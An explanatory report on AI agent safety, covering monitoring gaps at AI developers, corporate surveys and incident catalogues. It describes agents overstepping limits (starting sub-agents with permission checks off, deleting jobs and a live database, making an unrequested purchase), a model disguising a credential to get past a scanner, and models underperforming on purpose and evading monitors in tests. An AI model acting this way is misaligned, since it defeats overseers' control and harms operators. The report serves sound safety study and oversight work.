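An incident at Anthropic shows the risk of gaps in monitoring. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, because of outdated instructions, and one of them deleted many jobs. People discovered these agents only because the jobs were gone.

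Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from bypassing the checks. When it published the report, monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

Another gap was in the monitoring of model tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August after Claude models under test had broken into outside systems, acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the fact. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models. In its own high-risk tests, a new classifier checks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call, ends the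 task and alerts a person.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. This summary does not give coverage or recall for any of the companies, so it can't be used to rank them.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Monitors read the chain of thought because it can reveal an intention that isn't clear from the agent's actions. When OpenAI's long-running model disguised the credential, it wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to get past the scanner. This is evidence from real use that reasoning can expose misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens. A company is unlikely to know about the cases in which an agent hid its intention.

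As part of its review, METR tested how much it matters that monitors can read a model's reasoning. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for three weeks in February and March 2026, acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR estimates that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, because they needed to reason in ordinary language to do difficult tasks.

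That conclusion may not hold for newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

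In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. These laboratory results do not show that Astra tries to evade monitors without being instructed to.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. But, leaving false alarms aside,

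number of flags = number of tasks × rate of misbehaviour × recall.

The number of flags would therefore also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor caught half as much of it. Astra also did better in other alignment tests, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. To find out how much, OpenAI would need to measure the monitor's recall separately for each model.

When OpenAI released Astra, it extended monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI also says the results show a need for ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on its chain of thought.

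According to Fortune (2026), several outside safety experts were more worried about the models that will follow Astra. Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Without readable reasoning, monitors would have only the agent's actions and messages to go on, much as Anthropic's monitors did when the METR researcher fooled them.

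## What company surveys say about permissions, inventories and records

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their own agents because they build the models, run the software around them and keep the logs. Most other companies get agents from several vendors, and employees sometimes start new ones without telling the security team. These companies have to know that an agent exists and what it can access before they can monitor it. Consultancies, software vendors and the trade press have asked thousands of managers how well their companies keep track of their agents. The answers are mostly alarming, but several of the surveys were paid for by firms that sell the controls these companies lack.

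### Six controls

An inventory lists every agent a company runs, ideally with each agent's purpose and owner. If the online retailer had kept one, its security team would at least have known that a coding agent could log in to its databases.

An agent with a separate identity logs in under its own name. Many agents instead use a person's login or a shared one, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026). If the retailer's agent had used the engineer's login, the database log would record the deletion of the customer table under the engineer's name.

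Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An agent with a login for only the test database could not have deleted the live table, even if it misunderstood the request.

Some agents need powerful access to do their jobs, so a company can also use software outside the model to check whether each action is authorized before allowing it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without authorizing everything it could do there. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that is allowed to issue refunds. Each refund may be permissible, but issuing hundreds of them is probably not part of the agent's task.

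A replayable record lets a company reconstruct what an agent did and in what order. The retailer would need one to check whether the agent had changed anything else before it deleted the table. The last control is retirement, which means removing an agent's logins and permissions when the company stops using it. Otherwise, anyone who finds the old password can still log in.

Only least privilege and a check at the moment an agent acts could have prevented the retailer's accident. The other controls help a company find its agents, trace what they did or reduce the number of forgotten logins.

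### What companies report having

Two surveys from 2026 cover most of these controls. The first, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), uses 418 online responses that the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) collected from IT and security professionals in January. CSA is a non-profit that promotes good practice in computer security. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire. CSA says its own analysts interpreted the answers.

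Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, a security vendor that sells a gateway for checking agents' actions. The respondents worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, according to Cequence's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*. The EMA percentages below come from Mascellino (2026), *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

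| Control | Finding | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 82% discovered an agent in the past year that they had not known about | CSA |
| | 47% lack a reliable inventory | EMA |
| Separate identity | 54.5% require and enforce it for every agent | EMA |
| Least privilege | 32.7% apply it | EMA |
| Authorization at the moment of action | 34.2% check it | EMA |
| Replayable record | About 46% cannot easily produce a complete one for the past 30 days | EMA |
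| Retirement | 21% have a formal process | CSA |

Some of these findings are less dramatic than they look. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes the 47% without a reliable inventory as lacking an "automated, centralized inventory", so they could include a company with eight agents and an accurate spreadsheet. The question about records asked whether a company could easily produce a complete one. A company with all the data spread across four systems would have to answer no, as would one that never kept a log.

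Respondents to the CSA survey most often found unknown agents in internal automation and scripts (51%) and on platforms for building AI tools (47%), but 40% found them in purchased software with built-in automation. An agent that a supplier switched on in an update is a different problem from one that an employee gave a production password. 41% of respondents had found unknown agents more than once in the year, which suggests that their companies had not fixed the cause.

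SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports the other answers to the question about least privilege. About 38% of respondents give agents broad standing access and review it periodically, and another 8% give the same access but review it rarely or never. Nearly 11% give an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9% have no consistent process. Cequence's release describes everyone outside the 33% as running on broad standing permissions, but only 46% chose an answer that fits this description.

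The release also misstates a finding about abandoned pilots. Cequence reports that 31% of pilots "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned", but the 31% is a share of respondents. According to TechInformed, EMA asked what happened to *most* of the pilots that did not reach production, and 19% of respondents said they were paused and 12% said they were discontinued or abandoned. Cequence adds that many of the pilots left working credentials behind, but gives no number. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) has better evidence on retirement. Only 19% of its respondents were highly confident that they fully retire their agents.

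The wording of a survey question can greatly affect the result. In the EMA survey, 3% of respondents said that their agents share or inherit credentials. In a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, reported in its *Agentic security*, credential sharing affected nearly two-thirds of agent fleets. VentureBeat seems to have counted any sharing, while EMA's respondents probably chose the answer that best described their company's policy. A company that requires separate identities but has a few agents on a shared login would then not be in EMA's 3%.

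### What counts as an incident

The CSA and EMA surveys both have a headline figure of 65%, but they measured different things. In the CSA survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one "AI agent-related incident" in the past year. In the EMA survey, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access. An agent that was stopped after opening a folder it wasn't authorized to open would count in the EMA survey, but a CSA respondent might not call it an incident. An agent that leaked customer data while staying within its intended scope and access could count only in the CSA survey.

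The surveys differ even more on harm. EMA's 65% consists of 29% who reported an incident with a measurable impact on the organization and 36% who reported a near miss. No CSA respondent reported an incident without material business impact, so the comparable figures for harm are probably 65% for CSA and 29% for EMA. CSA respondents may have counted only events that did damage as incidents. They most often reported data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and financial losses (35%).

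A company with one harmful event and fifty near misses would presumably have chosen the answer about impact in EMA's survey, so it would not be counted in the 36%. EMA's figures therefore don't show that near misses are only slightly more common than harmful events.

An earlier CSA survey for another security vendor, Zenity, collected 445 responses in September and November 2025, according to Claw Times. The CSA reported that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent and 53% had seen agents exceed their permissions. The share may have risen from 47% to 65% within a few months, since companies were adding agents quickly, but some of the difference may come from wording, because "security incident" is a narrower term than "incident".

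The highest figure comes from IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), in which 80 percent of surveyed executives reported that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. The survey firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives for IBM between 14 and 24 September 2026, at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

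| Survey | Sponsor | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA, late 2025 | Zenity | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| | | An agent exceeding its permissions | 53% |
| CSA, January 2026 | Token Security | An agent-related incident | 65% |
| EMA, published August 2026 | Cequence | An agent acting out of scope | 65% |
| | | An agent acting out of scope, with measurable impact | 29% |
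| Censuswide, September 2026 | IBM | An AI-related incident that reached senior leaders | 80% |

IBM's 80% cannot be an incident rate for agents. The question also covered data exposure, security breaches and mistaken decisions by any kind of AI, and only 35% of the executives said they were running agents in production. Even if every one of those had an incident, at least

80% − 35% = 45%

of all respondents had an incident reach senior leaders without having an agent in production. That is more than half of the respondents who reported one. A few of these incidents may have come from pilots, but many probably had nothing to do with agents.

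An incident that reaches the board may also reflect good management. Market Business News notes that escalation does not show whether the organization resolved the problem. The 80% would include a company whose staff report every AI mistake to the chief technology officer, but not one that hides its mistakes. Among those with an incident, 40% said they changed their AI policy in response. The others may have repaired the software or retrained staff.

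Counting by company also makes agents look more dangerous as companies add more of them. More than 43% of EMA's respondents had between six and 20 agents, and nearly 40% had more than 20. If each agent has a 5% chance of acting out of scope, independently of the others, then a company with 20 agents has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of seeing this happen at least once. The 65% in the EMA survey is therefore compatible with agents that mostly stay within their limits. It is also compatible with agents that exceed them every week, because a company with one such event counts the same as a company with a hundred.

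### Sampling error, selection and sponsors

If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error for a percentage *p* among *n* respondents would be about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A figure of 65% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with the CSA's 418 respondents and 7 points with EMA's 202. IBM's 80% would have a margin of only 1.4 points. But none of these surveys drew its respondents at random from all companies that use agents, and a larger sample doesn't correct the bias that can result.

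The bias can be much larger than the margin. Suppose 30% of companies with agents have had an incident, and managers at those companies are four times as likely to answer a survey about agent security. Incidents would then appear in

(0.30 × 4) / (0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 63%

of the answers, however many people responded. The bias could also run the other way, since a company in the middle of a lawsuit over a data leak may tell its staff not to answer.

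Respondents may also not know the answers. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that the CSA surveyed 228 other IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that companies divide up responsibility for how agents log in and what they can access. The person who fills in a questionnaire may therefore know only part of the answer. EMA's respondents at least worked close to the subject, with 91% in technology functions.

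Managers elsewhere in a business may know less. The research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue about five types of AI, from chatbots to process automation. For each type, more than half said the systems could act without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, points out that the answers reflect what managers believe is running. The five types also include plain text generators, so many of the systems would not be agents.

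Several sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their survey found. Token Security sells software that discovers agents, and its survey found that 82% of respondents had unknown agents. EMA recommends checking authorization when an agent acts, which Cequence's gateway does. Dasher, Cequence's vice president of marketing, ends his article about the survey by offering the product. IBM sells AI technology and consulting. Even if nobody falsified an answer, a sponsor that helps write the questions can ask about the weaknesses its product addresses, and its press office can then choose the worst results for the headline.

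The sponsor's interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but not to reject the advice. A company would benefit from a list of its agents whether or not it buys software to make one.

### Did companies become more cautious in August?

VentureBeat's surveys seem to show companies losing trust in agents within a month. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said that they already allowed some production changes that passed automated tests to go ahead without human review, or were working towards it. In August, the share fell to 56%, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026).

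In August, 32% of respondents with autonomous agents let them do this, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were building towards it, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

The samples are small. VentureBeat surveyed 108 companies in July, according to Renascence, and had 140 respondents in August, of whom 16% did not deploy autonomous agents. That leaves about 118. If both groups were random samples, and if all 108 companies in July had agents, the margin of error for the difference would be

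1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 108 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 118) ≈ 12 percentage points.

The 19-point fall is larger than that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the respondents were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, so the August group may have worked at more cautious companies.

Plumb notes that 53% of August's respondents had the final say over AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. This difference can't explain the fall, because in both months these decision-makers were more willing than average to go without human review (88% in July and 61% in August). Having more of them should have raised August's figure.

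Another result suggests the groups differed in ways nobody measured. The share using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, and large companies rarely adopt new tools that quickly. If a difference in respondents explains much of that rise, it could also explain much of the fall in trust.

The June survey also makes the fall look less like a trend. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in June, 66% of 157 companies allowed such changes or were working towards them, so the series runs from 66% to 75% to 56%. If June's figure covers only companies with autonomous agents, as August's 56% does, the difference between the two months is about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 12. If it covers all respondents, the matching August figure is 47%, and the fall is clearer. Either way, three surveys of different people can't establish a direction.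 A few more months of data from the same panel would be much better evidence.

### How far the samples are from ordinary businesses

Far fewer companies run agents than someone reading only these surveys might think. In EMA's sample, 46% were scaling them across several departments, but only 21.7% of US businesses used AI of any kind in July 2026, according to CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors*, which cites an analysis of US Census Bureau data. The Bureau designs its survey to represent all US businesses with employees except farms, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

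These results don't contradict each other, because EMA surveyed only organizations that were deploying or evaluating agents, while the Census figure counts all firms equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, but the share was 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Among individuals, about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

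The Census data do limit how far anyone can generalize the incident figures. Suppose every US business that uses AI has agents, and 65% of those businesses have seen one act out of scope. The share among all US businesses would then be

0.217 × 0.65 ≈ 14%.

The "65% of enterprises" in several headlines comes from a survey of 202 respondents at large organizations with a particular interest in agents. The true figure for businesses in general is probably well below that, because many use AI only to write text or analyse data, and small firms with one or two agents have fewer chances to see one go wrong.

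The Census survey also changed in November 2025, when the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions" instead of in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Comparisons across that date are unreliable. The survey also can't replace the sponsored ones on safety, because its figure on AI use doesn't show who has agents or what those agents can access.

### Confidence without enforcement

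The most credible finding in these surveys is that companies are more confident about their controls than their own descriptions of those controls justify. In the EMA survey, 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 32.7% applied least privilege. Even if everyone who applied it was also confident, at least

94% − 32.7% ≈ 61%

of respondents were confident without applying it.

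Some of that 61% may have good reasons. A company that grants broad access but reviews it every month could reasonably be somewhat confident that little of it is excessive. Confidence is harder to justify for the 28% or so who rarely or never review broad access, copy the deployer's permissions or have no consistent process. Only 6% of the whole sample lacked confidence, so at least 22% were confident despite one of these three arrangements.

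Selection bias explains a gap between confidence and controls less easily than it explains an incident rate, because the same people reported both their confidence and their controls. If mainly troubled companies had responded, their confidence should have been low, and if mainly well-run companies had responded, more of them should have had the controls. Selection would produce the gap only if the people who responded were unusually overconfident.

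The gap also appears in EMA's question about identities, where 32.2% of respondents said that their company requires a separate identity for each agent but doesn't consistently enforce the rule. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with confidence, because respondents admitted the gap in a single answer. In the CSA survey, 66% had clear guardrails that define what agents may do. But when an agent exceeds its scope, 11% block the action automatically, 38% require a person to approve it, and 24% only log it. At least 17% therefore had clear guardrails but neither blocked an action outside them nor required a person to approve it.

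Some conclusions in the press releases are weaker than others. A company might be highly confident that it can see its agents because it recently searched for them and found some it didn't know about. The CSA, however, treats the 82% who found unknown agents as contradicting the 68% who were highly confident. Similarly, a review that stops an unsafe deployment may be working as intended, but EMA's report takes the 68% whose reviews had delayed or stopped a deployment as a sign that governance arrives too late.

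The wording of a question can also inflate reported confidence. Many people will say they are "somewhat confident" about almost anything they are responsible for, and nearly half of the 94% in EMA's survey chose that answer. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), only 18% were highly confident in their current identity and access systems. Rubrik, a data security company, found that just 23% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders had full visibility of their agents, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. The size of the gap therefore depends a lot on the question, although its direction is the same in the EMA and CSA results.

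Randolph Barr, Cequence's head of security, thinks the confidence usually reflects compliance, meaning a policy exists and people have agreed to follow it. He advises companies to list their agents and check whether each one does only what it was set up to do, and whether it has its own access or inherited its creator's. The retailer could start by choosing ten agents at random and comparing what each can access with what it used in the past month. It could also time how long it takes to reconstruct what one agent did over the last 30 days. These checks don't require buying a product, and they would give the retailer facts about its own agents that surveys of other companies can't provide.

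## What incident catalogues show

Incident catalogues describe individual failures, and readers can trace each record to its source. Company surveys, which count managers who remember an incident, reveal little about what the agents did. The most carefully documented catalogue for agents, the Agent Incident Registry, had 487 records in September 2026. Other collections range from 44 to 13,602 entries, mainly because their compilers count different things.

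### Faults, near misses, demonstrations and harm

The same defect could lead to four different catalogue entries. Suppose the online retailer's coding agent misreads dates written in the European style. This is a software fault, meaning a defect in a program, whether or not anyone suffers from it. If the fault leads the agent to try to delete this month's orders, but a permission check stops it, the retailer has had a near miss. If a researcher uses a test account to show that a crafted date makes the agent delete orders, the researcher has demonstrated a weakness. Harm is realized only when the retailer or another real party loses something.

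Replit's agent caused actual harm in July 2025 when it deleted a company's live database. Nobody had attacked the agent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. According to the public account, it happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database.

The Microsoft 365 Copilot case, from a month earlier, is only a demonstration. Copilot could leak data without the user clicking on the crafted email, although it retrieved the email only when the user asked for something. The title of the academic paper about the weakness calls it a "real-world" exploit. The product was real, but Kumar and colleagues found no customer who had lost data. An attacker may still have used the weakness without anyone noticing or reporting it.

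Near misses are rare in the registry, probably because few companies publish them. Of its 202 attacks and accidents, 179 caused harm, so at most 23 could be near misses. In the EMA survey, by contrast, more respondents reported a near miss than an incident with measurable impact.

### How the registry works

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation that establishes the event. Another 52 leads lacked such a source, so the team left them out of the statistics.

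This rule establishes only that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true. One curator assigned or settled the labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently. Each event counts as one record regardless of its size, whether it is a campaign with thousands of victims or a single deleted database.

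The headline figure covers only part of the registry. An agent acted in 380 records. In most of the others, the AI system was the target or a person acted on its output. Excluding 44 records of physical machines that don't use generative AI leaves 336, of which 81 (24%) involved realized harm.

### Why 24% does not measure risk

Kumar and colleagues sort records into four classes by how the event became public. They give the counts for the full registry, and adding up the cells of their breakdown by autonomy gives the counts for the 336:

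| How the event became public | All records | With harm | Generative agent acted | With harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Attacks and accidents usually become public because they did harm, whereas researchers who find a weakness normally try not to hurt anyone. Harm occurred in 78 of the 94 attacks and accidents (83%), but in only 3 of the 242 disclosures and demonstrations (1.2%). The headline is the average of these two shares, weighted by the number of records:

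(94 × 83% + 242 × 1.2%) / 336 ≈ 24%.

The share of records that involve harm depends mostly on how many demonstrations researchers published. The largest source, an independent security research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved harm. Without that site, the share rises to 31% (81 of 261). The ten largest sources together supplied 170 records but only 14 cases of harm, and without them the share is 40% (67 of 166). The 40% is no better as an estimate of risk, because it also doesn't account for how much agents are used overall.

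#### Fully autonomous agents

Harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems, compared with 8% for assistants. It would be easy to conclude that autonomy makes agents about seven times as dangerous, but the mix of records explains nearly all of the difference:

| Level of autonomy | Records | With harm | Attacks and accidents | With harm among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 |
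| Needs approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 of 33 |

The share of records with harm rises almost in step with the share that are attacks or accidents. Among attacks and accidents alone, harm is common at every autonomy level. Kumar and colleagues calculated that if every level had the same mix of classes, the shares with harm in the full registry would be 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from assistants to fully autonomous systems. However, some combinations of level and class contain only one or two records.

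The team assigns each record a level based on how independently the agent acted in the event, regardless of what the product normally allows. An agent that usually asks for approval but deletes a database without asking could therefore count as semi-autonomous, which would move that harmful event out of the approval row.

These findings do not show that autonomy is safe. Only two of the 336 records are attacks or accidents involving agents that needed approval. Approval may have prevented other failures, few people may run agents that way, or the failures may have been too small to report. Researchers would need to know how many sessions ran at each level of autonomy to choose between these explanations.

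### What other collections count

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 breakdowns between people and AI systems. To support its proposal for governing agents in companies, *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) coded 62 failures. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,602 faults from 40 open-source projects. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

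| Collection | What one entry is | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 487 | A disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability | One person labelled the records and another checked them |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues, 199 | An incident in which an agent's choice did harm or served an attacker | AI models searched, checked sources and labelled; an author checked 30 |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 695 | An incident in which the interaction between a person and an AI system failed | Two researchers screened and coded records from two public repositories |
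| Telukunta and colleagues, 62 | A failure of a multi-step agent, or an exploit shown on a production system | Two AI models coded public reports; the first author settled disagreements |
| Shah and colleagues, 13,602 | A closed issue or merged code change about a fault | Keywords and an AI model filtered the items; researchers analysed 385 by hand |
| METR, 44 | An agent's action clearly against the user's intention | METR used its own tests, public documents and company reports; an AI model graded severity |

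The largest collection, by Shah and colleagues, is the least informative about accidents. It draws on popular Python projects on GitHub and counts both problem reports and code fixes, so one fault may appear twice. The model that filtered the items agreed with human judgement about 85% of the time in a sample of 68. Among the 385 faults analysed by hand, the most common causes were mismatched data formats (28%) and changes in software a project relies on (22%). Only 37 of the 385 came from finished applications, while 234 came from frameworks for building agents.

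Faults like these may crash a program without harming anyone. In a study that Wang, Alam and colleagues cite, Hasan and Biswas examined 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools and found 547 operational safety failures (3.3%). If the share were similar in other agent software, counting every fault as a safety failure would overstate the number of safety failures about thirtyfold.

Many of the 695 interaction failures involve systems that are not agents as NIST uses the term. Wang, Zhu and colleagues classed 453 of the failures (65%) as low autonomy, meaning that the user takes part in each step. In one of these, the Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist in 2023. Their high-autonomy group includes a driver's fatal crash while using Tesla's Autopilot.

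The most common failure in that collection, with 261 incidents, is an AI system going beyond what the user asked for. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. In another case, a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Only the first case involved an agent.

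The size of the collection of 62 coded failures depended on which model screened the reports. Telukunta and colleagues started with 50 incidents, added 13 after a check with a second company's model, and later removed one. They conclude that 82% of the failures involved more than one of four "layers": the single agent, groups of agents, human supervision and operations. That figure depends on the secondary layers assigned to each incident, and the two models' lists of secondary layers overlapped by only 17% on average. The first author settled the disagreements, but other researchers might well arrive at a different percentage.

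Such counts are a poor basis for ranking companies because they depend on how much each company publishes. Anthropic's published model documentation supplied 21 of the 44 incidents in METR's list, and an OpenAI post supplied three. A ranking by count would make Anthropic look far worse than a competitor that published nothing. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* page gives a similar warning about its own records: "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

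METR also chose the 18 incidents from its own tests out of more than 100 cases of cheating, because they seemed the most interesting. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs. But METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents, and an agent that had erased the evidence would be among the hardest to find.

### Attacks and accidents

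Prompt injection is common in the catalogue of 199 incidents but rare among those that caused real-world harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues attribute 82 incidents (41%) to untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection. Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that did harm in the wild.

No attacker was involved in 62 of those 72 incidents (86%). The agents most often acted on the wrong target, such as a production database instead of a test copy (23 incidents), or took a drastic step that nobody had to confirm (21). Data loss was the most common harm (32 cases). The retailer's deleted customer table would fit this pattern, and a filter for malicious instructions would not have prevented the deletion.

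The labels are good enough to support that broad pattern. Two AI models labelled each incident independently, and a third settled disagreements. The third model also labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the earlier answers. Its new labels matched the earlier ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases, but on the cause in only 55, so the counts for particular causes are less certain.

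The registry has a much lower share of accidents. Among its 81 harmful records in which a generative agent acted, 34 (42%) had no attacker. Much of the gap probably comes from different inclusion rules. Enkrypt AI says the registry's "in the wild" class covers attacks, misuse and campaigns. Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, and count ten attack campaigns separately from their 72 incidents. The two collections also cover different periods. Accidents appear to be a substantial part of the reported harm, but it is unclear from either collection whether they are the larger part.

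#### The jump in 2026

Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. At that rate, the full-year total would be about 92, roughly seven times the 2025 total. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59.

Greater use of agents could account for much of the increase. Claude Code's user base, for example, doubled early in the year. Journalists may also have paid more attention to agents, and recent reports may be easier to find in a search done in late 2026.

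The catalogue also grows when AI developers start to publish incidents from their own evaluations, even if their agents behave no worse than before. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 62 were harmful accidents and one was a demonstration. Nearly all of the other 27 must come from developers' evaluations. Developers disclosed several breaches by agents under test in 2026.

The increase doesn't show that an agent was more likely to cause an accident in a given session in 2026 than in 2025. It is still a useful warning to operators, because more accidents mean that more companies have something to repair.

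### How patchy the coverage is

Two well-known repositories of AI incidents often record different events. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared entries with "agent" in the title in the AIAAIC Repository (20 entries) and the AI Incident Database (16 entries). Only six incidents appeared in both, or 20% of the 30 different incidents across the two lists. Someone who used only the AI Incident Database would have missed 14 of the 30.

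It is tempting to use the overlap to estimate how many incidents neither repository recorded. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals and then counting the marked ones in a second catch. The AI Incident Database has 6 of the other repository's 20 incidents, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all such incidents, its 16 entries imply a total of

(20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53.

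This would mean that 23 incidents are missing from both repositories. But the calculation assumes that an incident's presence in one doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. Both rely heavily on media reports, so a famous incident is likely to appear in both and an unreported one in neither.

Suppose agents cause 1,000 accidents, of which 40 reach the press. Each repository independently records half of those 40, so each has 20 accidents, and they share ten. The formula gives

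(20 × 20) / 10 = 40.

It correctly estimates the number of accidents in the press and misses the other 960 completely.

Other problems could make the estimate too high. Each repository's editors write their own titles, so the comparison would miss an incident that appears in both but has "agent" in only one title. The repositories may also define incidents differently. With so few shared incidents, chance also affects the estimate, which would have been 80 with four shared incidents and 40 with eight.

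The same study shows how unstable the method is. A broader search of both repositories found 979 records, with only 29 duplicates between them. The formula then gives an estimated total of more than 7,000, over seven times the number of different records found. For entries with "agent" in the title, the estimate was less than twice the number found.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues used a much safer method to estimate how many incidents their search had missed. They drew 280 records at random from the 2,775 that the search had not selected, and found that 23 (8.2%) belonged in the collection. The same share of all 2,775 would be about 228 missed incidents, so the 695 they found are roughly three quarters of the relevant incidents in the two repositories. The researchers could make this estimate because they had a complete list to sample from, but no such list exists for accidents that companies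 have not disclosed.

### What the catalogues are good for

A single well-documented record can show that a test is missing, even if nobody knows how common that kind of failure is. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, the benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases. The registry lists 12 attack surfaces (the kinds of system through which a failure can occur). InjecAgent's cases cover three: office assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). None covers the others, such as an agent's stored memory, plug-ins or groups of agents working together.

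InjecAgent also includes no failures without an attacker, while the registry includes 92. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the registry's counts imply that 44 of the 92 involve physical machines, which a test of software agents wouldn't be expected to cover. A generative agent acted in 38 of the other 48 failures, and 34 of those 38 caused harm.

InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, so these gaps are not a design fault. They become a problem if a company treats the score as a measure of general safety. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite a review by Li and others, which found that most of 40 agent safety benchmarks test risks from outside the agent. Several newer benchmarks do test cases where a harmless request goes wrong.

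#### Rebuilding an accident

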